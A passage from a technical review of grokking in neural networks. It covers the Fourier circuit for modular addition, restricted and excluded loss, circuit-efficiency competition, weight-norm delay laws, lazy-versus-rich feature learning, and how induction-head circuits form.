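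1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/113, and k takes five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the circuit's key frequencies.
2. It combines them using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the key frequencies.

Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct, so the right answer scores 5 if the five frequencies have equal weight. A single frequency would not separate the answers well. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which would score 1. With all five frequencies, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

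Nanda and colleagues checked this description by deleting parts of the calculation. When they kept only the key-frequency terms in the network's scores, its loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions through which the hidden neurons pass on those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability.

### Restricted and excluded loss

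The researchers turned these deletions into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its scores contain only the key-frequency terms and a constant. It is low if the circuit can answer questions by itself. Excluded loss, described at the start, is the training loss when the key-frequency terms are removed from the scores, so it is high if the network depends on the circuit.

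The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Excluded loss starts to rise about 8,000 passes before the test loss drops, a lead equal to 85% of the training up to that drop. Restricted loss also moves early, starting to fall during circuit formation. The Gini coefficient, which measures how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, gives little warning because it rises sharply only during cleanup.

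During circuit formation, the generalising circuit gets better at answering unseen questions, but memorised terms in the network's scores still lead it to wrong answers. Those terms help only on the training questions. By the start of cleanup, the circuit can handle the training questions with smaller weights, so weight decay removes the memorised terms and test performance jumps.

Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, found another early change in saved copies of the same network. An ideal version of the circuit would multiply complex numbers, which turns a tiny circle of inputs into another circle. The real network turns the circle into an ellipse. The researchers measured this distortion at 500 points in training, on a scale where the ideal circuit scores zero. The median fell from 0.94 at the start to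 0.39 after training, and most of the fall came before the main growth of the circuit.

This measure is hard to use as a warning, though. Two of the five frequencies started close to their final distortion, and the finding comes from a single run. Calculating the distortion also requires knowing the key frequencies, as does calculating restricted and excluded loss.

### Efficiency and the size of the dataset

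Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned the idea of cleanup into a general theory of competition between circuits. According to the theory, three ingredients are enough to produce grokking:

- **Two kinds of circuit.** A generalising circuit and a memorising circuit can both answer the training questions, but only the generalising one works on new questions.
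- **Different efficiency.** The generalising circuit produces the same scores with smaller weights.
- **Different speed.** Training builds the memorising circuit first.

A circuit's efficiency is the size of the scores it produces for a given weight norm (the overall size of its weights). Efficiency matters because training continues after the network gets every answer right. Scaling up all the scores makes the network more confident and lowers its loss further, so training pushes the weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. A more efficient circuit gains more from the first force and loses less to the second, so it ends up stronger.

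Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer to a new example, so it doesn't need to change, but a memorising circuit has to store the example, which takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues therefore proposed a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. The network should eventually generalise if the dataset is well above this size and keep memorising if it is well below. The strength of weight decay should affect how long generalising takes but not the critical size.

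### A worked example of the lead

Suppose that on a test question at step t, the generalising circuit gives the right answer a score of w_G = t/1000, while the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer a score of w_M = 10 − t/750. If these are the only two answers with a real chance, the network behaves as follows:

| Step | w_G (right answer) | w_M (wrong answer) | Probability of the right answer |
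|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 8.67 | 0.05% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 6 | 5% |
| 4,286 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 3.33 | 84% |

The answer changes from wrong to right near step 4,286. A detector that fires when w_G passes 1 would fire at step 1,000, which is 3,286 steps before the change, or 77% of the steps leading up to it. With a threshold of 3, it would fire 1,286 steps before the change, or 30%.

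Training accuracy would not show any of this, because both circuits favour the right answer on a training question. The right answer's score is therefore w_G + w_M, which falls only from 10 to 8.6 by the time the test answer flips.

The lead also depends on how fast the memorising circuit declines. The answer would flip at step 2,727 if w_M fell twice as fast, and at step 10,000 if w_M stayed at 10. The generalising circuit would pass 1 at step 1,000 in every case, so an observer who measured only that circuit could not predict when the answer would flip.

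In this example, the gap between the two scores narrows at a constant rate, so the test loss falls from the first step, and an observer could extrapolate to the time of the flip without access to the weights. The test loss of the real addition network, however, stayed flat for 8,000 passes. That could happen if the memorised scores grew as fast as the circuit's, because the gap would then stay the same.

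Varma and colleagues observed joint growth of this kind in a randomly chosen training run on modular addition. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the scores from both circuits rose while the total size of the weights fell. By step 1,500, the generalising circuit's score for the right answer had overtaken the memorising circuit's. The test loss started to fall at step 3,500, about 2,000 steps after the crossover, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The crossover therefore came with about 57% of the 3,500 steps still to go before the test loss started to fall.

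The researchers separated the circuits by adding up the contributions of all 56 possible frequencies and attributing the rest of each score to memorisation. An observer could do this during training without knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, but would still need to know that the network adds by rotation. The researchers warn that the method tends to overestimate the generalising circuit, so the true crossover may have come later than step 1,500.

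### Why competition does not date the circuit

Competition explains how a circuit can form and stay hidden, but not when it forms. In the worked example, w_G grows from the first step only because that growth is built into the formula. Varma and colleagues also built a toy model in which both circuits are fixed tables of answers, and training adjusts only their strengths, w_G and w_M. In this model, the generalising circuit starts to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and then replaces the memorising one.

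The delay arises because the model represents each circuit's strength as the product of two subweights. How fast each subweight changes therefore depends on the size of the other, as in the two-weight network. One subweight in each pair starts at zero, and the other starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising one.

The training loss depends only on the sum w_G + w_M, so it pushes equally on both strengths. Without weight decay, w_G would stay at 1/40,000 of w_M, the square of the ratio between their starting subweights. With the published settings, weight decay stops w_M at about 6.7, when wrong answers still have a combined probability of roughly 12%. The remaining error keeps pushing both strengths up, but weight decay cancels this push for w_M and has almost no effect on w_G, which is still tiny. So w_G doubles about every 300 steps until it is large enough to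 affect the loss noticeably. It should end up eight times as large as w_M.

When the researchers gave both circuits the same starting subweights, the test loss fell together with the training loss and there was no grokking. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, it never grew. Grokking in this model therefore requires the generalising circuit to be both more efficient and slower to develop. But the slow growth follows directly from the chosen value of 0.005, and the paper lists why generalising circuits develop slowly in real networks as an open question. The theory is also incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay.

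### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers like the one in the original study, starting with efficiency. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. To get networks that mostly generalised, they trained others on large datasets and kept only the networks in which the rotation algorithm produced more than 95% of the scores. The memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same score when the dataset was larger, while dataset size made no difference to the weights the generalising networks needed. Efficiency varied considerably between random seeds.

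The theory also predicted a previously unreported effect, which the researchers named ungrokking. If a network that has generalised continues training on a dataset below the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution, so test accuracy should collapse. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 additions and then on small subsets. Once the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other additions fell from 100% to nearly zero. The change was sharp, and it happened at almost the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay. Ordinary forgetting usually involves training on new material, but these networks continued training only on examples they had already seen.

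Near the critical size, neither circuit should have much of an advantage, and the network might end up with a mixture of the two. The researchers called this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one that reached 83%. Other networks paused at a middling level for millions of passes before generalising fully. These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it.

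The critical size also depended on a network's history. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70% test accuracy, but networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

These experiments support the claim that efficiency determines which circuit the network ends up using. They do not test how long the generalising circuit exists before test accuracy improves.

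### Sparse networks and two-step facts

In another early study, very little sign of the generalising circuit appeared before grokking. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on sparse parity, the task that Barak and colleagues had used. Each input had 40 bits, three of which determined the label, and there were 1,000 training examples. After grokking, six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce all the network's predictions, which had previously depended on a much larger, dense group.

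The researchers then traced the few successful neurons back through training. Their weights were about the same size as those of other neurons until slightly before the jump in test accuracy, when they began to grow rapidly and the other neurons' weights shrank. The number of neurons the network needed dropped at the same time as the test loss, so neither measure changed long before test performance did. The weights may still have been turning towards the right bits earlier, but measuring their size would not show this.

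Merrill and colleagues also found that the early network does not always just memorise. Before grokking, a transformer learning modular addition had above-chance test accuracy, which matched the share of test questions it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. On division, where swapping doesn't work, accuracy was close to zero.

The competition theory also applies to tasks other than arithmetic. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts and on conclusions that combine two of them, just as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born. By the time the network fitted its training data, after about 14,000 steps, its accuracy on new combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. It needed around 50 times as long to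 get nearly all of them right.

The intermediate person was already identifiable in the middle of the network when grokking began. The second step, in which the upper layers look up a fact about that person, grew during grokking. A probe for the intermediate person would therefore have given an early signal but detected only half of the circuit.

Wang and colleagues explain the outcome by counting what each circuit has to store. If the training data contain nine conclusions for every basic fact, a memorising circuit stores ten items per fact, the fact itself and its nine conclusions. A generalising circuit stores at most two copies of the fact, one for each step. A higher ratio of conclusions to facts made the network generalise sooner, but a larger dataset with the same ratio did not. They therefore argue that what matters is the make-up of the data rather than a critical dataset size.

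### What later studies confirmed and changed

The competition account is still in use. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues present ungrokking and semi-grokking as predictions that experiments confirmed. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) derives how the boundary between memorising and generalising scales in two-layer nonlinear networks.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) provides the best new evidence on relative speed. Song and Ye measured how long small transformers took to learn modular division and to memorise an equal amount of random data. The smaller models learned division before they could have memorised the examples, so they generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise. Larger models memorised faster, and above a certain size they grokked in every run.

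Ranking ten moduli by the model size at which the two times were equal gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which consistent grokking began. But grokking began in models about 32% smaller than the size at which the times were equal. Song and Ye also point out that a network may be memorising while it learns to divide, so their measure of generalising speed is not independent of the competition between memorising and generalising.

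*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) tested when weight decay matters by applying it during only part of a 20,000-step run. Weight decay in only the first 5,000 steps left accuracy on new kinds of question at 15%, the same as with no weight decay. Weight decay only between steps 5,000 and 10,000 raised accuracy to 93%, about as high as weight decay throughout. We would expect this if weight decay favours one existing circuit over another, although accuracy alone can't show that one replaced the other.

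*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) removed weight decay after a network had grokked, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The paper concludes that weight decay drives the network's later compression, not its generalisation. The experiment shows that a generalising circuit can persist without weight decay once it has formed. But because weight decay was present until after grokking, the experiment can't show whether the circuit would have displaced the memorising one without it.

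The evidence for two separate circuits is weaker in language models. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised incorrect labels and still generalised. The generalising circuit overlapped heavily with the memorising one and appeared to be part of it. Cleanup would be harder in such a model, because removing the memorising circuit could damage the generalising one. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two strategies in a transformer that compete but also help each other develop.

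*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers use the same reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked, and that grokking only brings memorised facts into circuits that already exist. It also describes "fake grokking", in which test performance improves late but no generalising circuit forms, so a detector looking for that circuit would miss the improvement.

A delayed jump can also happen without a memorising circuit. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained a linear network that could not memorise its noisy data. Training error plateaued with test error well above it, then both fell abruptly when the network learned a second mode. This is closer to an escape from a saddle point than to the cleanup of a memorising circuit.

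Displacement is not always permanent. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) extended training far beyond grokking and found that test accuracy eventually dropped substantially. Ungrokking requires a smaller dataset, so circuit efficiency does not by itself explain a collapse that comes from longer training.

*Two Speeds of Learning*, another recent paper, describes the competition as one between a network's features and its output layer. Updates to the output layer favoured the training examples most strongly after the network had fitted them but before test accuracy rose. This bias was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok.

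Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured how far a network's output layer can lag behind its features. They trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31, using an unusual training method whose steps have a fixed length even when the gradient is small. At intervals, they fitted a separate output layer to the network's current features, using only the training examples. The separate layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen questions more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did.

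Unlike restricted and excluded loss, this test requires no knowledge of the finished circuit, so an observer could run it during training. But all 20 networks went on to generalise, so the experiment could not measure how often the test gives false alarms.

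## What sets the delay in grokking, and do features form during it or only at its end?

Competition between circuits explains which solution a network ends up using, but not how long the change takes. Several researchers have tried to calculate the delay from the network's weight norm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed in *Omnigrok* that the delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink the norm to a suitable value.

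In experiments that held the weight norm at a series of fixed values, the plot of training loss against norm formed an L, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. The test loss formed a U, with its minimum at a moderate norm. A network that starts with much larger weights soon fits the training data without moving far from its initial weights. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, so only weight decay still changes the weights, and test performance improves once the norm has fallen to the bottom of the U.

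To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another network from 100 examples. When the starting weights were twice their usual size, the strength of weight decay did not affect the time to fit the training data, but the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to that strength. When the starting weights were half their usual size, the network generalised quickly at every strength. They also produced delayed generalisation on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and using only 1,000 images, and they nearly eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task by holding the weight norm at a small value.

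### A logarithmic delay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If the gradient is negligible, the norm shrinks as e^(−ηλt) and the squared norm V as e^(−2ηλt). Let V_mem be the squared norm when the network has memorised its training data, and V_post the value at which it generalises. The delay is then

t = ln(V_mem/V_post) / (2ηλ).

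With η = 10⁻³ and λ = 1, the squared norm takes about 690 steps to fall fourfold and only twice as long to fall sixteenfold.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong et al., March 2026) proves upper and lower bounds of this logarithmic form for a class of training methods with weight decay, but the bounds do not determine the constant factor. In the paper's main formula, the squared norm shrinks at the rate ηλ, which would give about 1,390 steps in the example. The measured rate was about 1.4ηλ, which would give about 990. Truong et al. attribute the faster rate to AdamW, the training method they used. But plain weight decay shrinks the squared norm at 2ηλ, which is faster than the measured rate. A remaining gradient that pushes the weights up would explain the difference.

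The researchers checked the law in 293 training runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. The reported fits look strong, but the raw numbers agree with the law less closely:

| Prediction | Reported fit | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking time is inversely proportional to weight decay | R² = 0.97 | Ten times the weight decay cut the time sixfold |
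| Grokking time is inversely proportional to the learning rate | R² = 0.92 | A twentieth of the learning rate lengthened the time about 119-fold |
| Delay is proportional to the logarithm of the norm ratio | Correlation of 0.91 | From the smallest modulus to the largest, the predicted delay fell 1.7-fold and the measured delay 3.6-fold |

The norm ratio changed with weight decay, which accounts for part of the gap in the first row. At modulus 97, the delay was 3,320 steps for multiplication and about 950 for addition. But the logarithm of the norm ratio was only a fifth larger for multiplication, so something besides the norm ratio must lengthen the delay.

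The law did correctly predict when there would be no delay. In the sparse parity runs, the norm rose after memorisation instead of falling, and the networks learned the training and test questions at about the same time.

### Holding the norm fixed

If generalisation required the norm to fall to a particular value, a network whose norm could not fall would never generalise. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that the norm and grokking are widely observed to correlate, but that the causal relationship is unclear. In June 2026, Truong, Doan and colleagues, much the same group that had derived the delay law, tested the causal relationship directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, test accuracy reached 90% when the norm was about 54.6, and this value varied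 by only 1–2% as they changed the amount of training data.

They then repeated the runs with a clamp. After the network had memorised its training data, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple, ρ, of its natural value. The network still grokked at every norm they tried. They found the same pattern in a one-layer attention network without LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales activations to a fixed size. The median grokking times were:

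| Held norm as a multiple of the natural value, ρ | Two-layer network | Attention network without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 steps | 718 steps |
| 1.00 | 4,077 steps | 6,608 steps |
| 1.15 | 13,426 steps | 73,966 steps |

For the two-layer network, the time grows roughly as e^(7.5ρ), so a norm 10% higher roughly doubles it. The same coefficient fitted four moduli. In the attention network the coefficient is about 15, and a norm 10% higher makes the time almost five times as long. Growth slows at the top of the range, and at ρ = 1.30 the two-layer network took about 28,000 steps, roughly 30% less than the formula predicts. None of the runs at that norm and the standard learning rate had generalised by step 20,000, so a shorter experiment would have made it look as if a high norm prevents grokking.

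This exponential law is consistent with the logarithmic one because it gives the time to generalise when the norm cannot fall, whereas the logarithmic law gives the time the norm takes to fall.

Several controls support the view that the weight norm affects the delay. Holding the norm at its natural value caused no delay, so the repeated rescaling was not responsible. Rescaling the weights once and then training without further rescaling changed the grokking time by no more than about 15%, because training brought the norm back. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the held norm, whereas varying the norm over the range tested changed the delay about 19-fold.

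Truong and colleagues have weaker evidence for their claim that no setting of weight decay produces the clamp's slow, high-norm states. They compared the clamp only with weight decay at or above its usual strength. Elsewhere they report that a network with weaker decay grokked at a norm of 63, which matches the clamp at ρ = 1.15.

The law also does not hold with LayerNorm. Because LayerNorm rescales the activations, the size of the earlier weights has little effect on the output, and the total norm at grokking varied widely across settings. Only the norm of the last matrix, which turns activations into scores, stayed roughly constant. Holding any single group of weights above its natural norm at most doubled the delay. Most transformers use LayerNorm or similar normalisation, so the clamp results do not transfer directly to them. On sparse parity, holding the norm high had the same effect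 as using weaker weight decay.

The norm may matter mainly because it sets the size of the scores. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) reports a version of the clamp experiment in which the researchers also divided the network's scores by an adjustable number before calculating the loss, which changes the size of the scores but not the norm. Bringing the scores back to their usual size removed 83% of the extra delay with one modulus and 89% with another. Large scores probably delay grokking because they make the network very confident on its training questions, which leaves little gradient to change the weights.

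### Why a clock predicts no lead

We can infer very little from the norm about what a network has learned. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, halving every weight cuts all the scores to a quarter but doesn't change which is highest. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor therefore never corrects a wrong answer. For the answers to change, the weights must also change direction, and the delay law has no equation for that change.

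Two networks could follow the same norm curve but form their generalising circuits at different times. One might build its circuit early, with memorised scores masking the circuit's effect until the norm has fallen, while the other might not start building one until the last few hundred steps. If their squared norms start and end at the same values, the law predicts the same delay for both. A measured structural lead would be long in the first network and short in the second, so a delay law alone can't predict the lead.

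The norm itself is not a useful internal measure, because the lead it gives depends on the threshold chosen. In the example with a delay of 690 steps, the squared norm halves after about 350, so a threshold at half its starting value gives a lead of about 350 steps. A different threshold could give almost any other lead. The factor 1 − ηλ is also the same for every task, so it cannot show whether the network will ever learn a given one.

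Both studies also looked for structure, but the results were inconclusive. In the delay-law runs, between 10% and 16% of the energy in the network's outputs lay outside the final circuit's frequencies before grokking, and less than 0.4% afterwards. A random lookup table would have put about 80% outside them, so much of the structure seems to have been present before the jump. But the measurements were 500 steps apart, in runs that grokked within 2,000, and the frequencies were identified from trained networks. In the clamp study, the input weights concentrated on a few frequencies while the norm fell in free training, but this doesn't show that one change caused the other.

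### Features that change as the test loss falls

A different account says that the network first fits its training data with features that hardly change, then learns better ones. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, call the first phase lazy and the second rich. In the lazy phase, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output is approximately

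f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed set of features for each input x, and training changes only how the model combines them. The neural tangent kernel, which compares these gradients between inputs, therefore stays at its starting value.

Multiplying a network's output by a large number α makes the network lazier. If α is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same change in the output, so the network can fit its data before its features have changed much. Kumar and colleagues argue that large starting weights cause grokking in the same way, by making the network lazy.

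The derivation of the timing uses a network whose output is α times the average of φ(wᵢ · x) over its hidden units, where φ(h) = h + εh²/2. The correct output is ½(β · x)², so the network has to find the direction β. With D inputs, learning this function with the initial kernel takes on the order of D² examples, but a network that changes its features needs far fewer. Grokking can occur when the number of training examples is between these two amounts.

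Let M be the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the hidden units and w̄ the average of their weight vectors. The expected squared error on new inputs is exactly

¼[(|β|² − αε Tr M)/D]² + ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D.

Tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The first term measures whether the features have the right overall size, the second measures whether they point in the right direction, and the third measures the error from fitting a linear function when the target is purely quadratic. In the training run, the test loss first rose because the network was fitting a linear function. It fell when the weights began to align with β, after 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data.

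Because M appears directly in the test loss, the features cannot improve much without lowering that loss. Suppose w̄ is zero and αεM moves in a straight line from its starting value to ββᵀ. When it has covered a fraction q of the distance, the test loss has fallen to (1 − q)² of its starting value. If both thresholds are at the halfway point, the loss reaches its threshold first, at q = 0.29, so the lead is slightly negative. Even with the feature threshold at q = 0.1, the loss has already fallen by 19% when the features reach it.

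Changing α alone also made grokking vanish or become more pronounced in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. This shows that laziness controls the delay there, but it doesn't show that features and test loss change together. In the original run, the generalising circuit was forming well before the test loss fell.

### Features that form while the output still memorises

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, published in 2025, Tian analyses a two-layer network with hidden activations F, output weights V and correct answers Y, with averages subtracted from F and Y. At first the output layer learns to fit the training answers using random hidden features. The signal that reaches the hidden layer is

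G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ.

An exact fit would make Y − FV zero and stop the hidden layer from learning. Weight decay keeps the fit slightly short of exact. In the simplest case, different training examples have uncorrelated features of equal strength, so that FFᵀ is c times the identity matrix. The output layer then settles at V = FᵀY/(c + λ), which gives

FV = cY/(c + λ),  G = λYYᵀF/(c + λ)².

If c = 1 and λ = 0.01, the network's outputs on the training examples are 99% of their targets, but the hidden layer still receives a signal of about 0.0098 YYᵀF, so the hidden units continue to learn from the labels.

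The part of this signal that reaches unit j depends only on that unit's own activation. With X for the training inputs and σ for the activation function, the unit's weights move according to

dwⱼ/dt ∝ λ∇E(wⱼ),  E(wⱼ) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xwⱼ)‖².

Each unit climbs towards a feature that correlates strongly with the answers, independently of the other units. Many units can do this at once, so the features need not appear one by one. The units interact later, when those with similar features push each other apart and the gradient shifts towards features that are still missing.

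For modular addition with an odd modulus and squaring units, Tian proved that every local maximum of E is a wave of a single frequency. All frequencies give the same maximum value, so the theory does not predict which one a unit will learn.

The main difference between the two accounts is whether the features can change while the test loss stays flat. In the lazy phase, dwⱼ/dt is too small to change the features. In Tian's second stage, dwⱼ/dt is proportional to λ∇E(wⱼ), and the features can change substantially before the output layer makes good use of them. Kumar and colleagues' main example rules out this hidden progress because it fixes every output weight at 1, so any change in the features directly affects the output. They report that the same mechanism causes grokking when the output weights are trainable, but the exact formula for the test loss no longer applies.

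In Tian's theory, the hidden units learn at a speed proportional to the weight decay λ when λ is small, so the time to form features scales as 1/λ. The norm-based delay law predicts the same scaling. Finding a delay that scales as 1/λ therefore does not show whether the network was only shrinking its weights during the delay or was building features throughout it.

Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on 2,016 examples of addition modulo 71. As the theory predicts, the output weights changed a lot before the hidden weights did. Networks without weight decay did not grok in this setting. When Tian started the output weights at zero to give the hidden layer a cleaner early signal, features formed faster, up to ten times faster in some deeper networks.

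The theory implies that features can form before test performance improves, but it does not predict how long before, because Tian did not derive how long each stage lasts. For addition modulo M, on the order of M log M training examples are enough to preserve the single-frequency maxima of E. With too few examples, the hidden units can still climb E and reach a maximum that only memorises the training data. A detector that responded to movement in the hidden weights would then give a false alarm, because test performance would not improve.

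The separate output layers that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted succeeded early. This result is closer to Tian's account, but it does not show that the equation for E describes how those features formed.

### Grokking without weight decay

The delay law cannot explain every case of grokking, because some networks grok without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its norm rose. The theorem that the norm must fall assumes weight decay, so it does not cover this run.

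Weight decay may often be necessary for a more practical reason. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors caused many failures to grok. A network normally turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits, so when the right answer's score is about 17 higher than the others, their exponentials are too small to change the total. The computer then gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1, and that example stops contributing to the gradient.

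More precise arithmetic delayed this collapse and let test performance rise further. With StableMax, a function that grows more slowly with the scores, in place of softmax, networks grokked on several common tasks without any regularisation. In these cases, grokking required a gradient that lasted long enough but did not require the norm to shrink. This fits the finding that the size of the scores accounts for most of the norm's effect in the clamp experiment.

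Tian's theory also allows for grokking without weight decay. Before the output layer has fitted the data, the signal to the hidden layer grows roughly in proportion to t YYᵀF. If fitting is slow, or the learning rate is high, the hidden units can receive enough of this signal to start learning features before the signal disappears. Weight decay maintains the signal after fitting, so in the theory it is sufficient for feature learning but not necessary.

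### A delay with no hidden features

Test accuracy can lag behind training accuracy even in a model with no hidden layer. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a classifier that multiplies the inputs by a weight vector w, adds a bias b, and chooses a class from the sign of the result. In this setting, the correct boundary passes through the origin, so the best bias is zero. The model is trained without weight decay, and the norm of w grows throughout training.

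Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, dominate the gradient. If one class has more of them, the bias moves away from zero and settles at a constant value b. Meanwhile the length of w grows as (2/γ) ln t, where γ is the width of the gap between the two classes. The learned boundary is therefore at a distance of about

|b|/‖w‖ = γ|b|/(2 ln t)

from the origin. Bringing it within a distance d takes about exp(γ|b|/(2d)) steps. Doubling the bias squares the wait, so 1,000 steps would become a million.

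In simulations with two inputs, the training examples with unbalanced support vectors produced biases close to the predicted values. Accuracy on ordinary test points approached 100% within about 100 passes, but accuracy on test points near the boundary rose, fell, and recovered only after roughly 100,000 passes or more. Vedantam and colleagues say this is not grokking in its usual form, and the delay depends on testing the model near the boundary. But the result shows that a long delay alone is not evidence that hidden features are forming.

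The distance |b|/‖w‖ is an internal measure that changes steadily while the model recovers. But it also determines how many test points near the boundary the model misclassifies, so it gives no earlier sign of recovery than accuracy on those points does. The same drift appeared in the last layer of a deep network that learned to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. The boundary moved away from the origin for about 10,000 steps and then came back, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed near 100%.

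## Why do the parts of an attention circuit form before the ability they support?

Some of a transformer's abilities depend on several attention heads working one after another. Researchers can measure each head separately to check whether one part of a circuit has formed before the whole circuit works.

### Attention and the induction head

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, an attention head calculates three vectors called the query, key and value. To compare the current position's query with the key at that position and each earlier one, it multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. The softmax function turns these sums into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine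 what it copies.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit that continues a sequence the text has already contained. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later repeats "Marie". Two heads in different layers produce the prediction "Curie":

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Curie" then also carries the information that "Marie" came just before.
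2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "Marie" with this information, finds a match at "Curie", and copies "Curie" to the output.

This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones. It is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier parts of its input to predict later parts better, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads appeared in the same window, so there was no clear evidence that they formed first. The researchers had only 15 snapshots of each large model, so they could easily have missed a short gap between the two changes.

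One-layer models never made this jump, because they had no earlier layer to supply the previous-token information. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a head could mix each token's key with the key of the token before it, which meant the model no longer had to learn the first part of the circuit. With this change, one-layer models gained the ability, and larger models gained it earlier than they had without it. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training removed almost all in-context learning.

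For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later removed the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and the models' predictions on an artificial sequence task fell to chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

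### Why a product delays every part

Let a be the strength with which the previous-token head passes on its information, b the strength of the matching step, and c the strength of the copying step. If any of them is zero, the circuit does nothing, so a simple model of its output is the product abc. With a target of 1 and a loss of ½(1 − abc)², gradient flow gives

da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

and similar equations for b and c. If b and c are both 0.01, a grows at a rate of only 0.0001, however useful it will be later.

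Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a version of this model in which each part is a vector. They showed that fixing some parts at their final values changes the shape of the loss curve. With single numbers that start at 0.01, the equations give these times for the output to reach half its final strength:

| Parts fixed at 1 from the start | Time to half strength |
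|---|---|
| None | 99.1 |
| One | 4.6 |
| Two | 0.7 |

The plateau disappears only when two parts are fixed. The remaining part then improves fastest at the start and levels off.

When nothing is held fixed, this equation is the same as the one for the three-matrix linear network described earlier, so the parts again form ahead of the output by only 1% of the wait.

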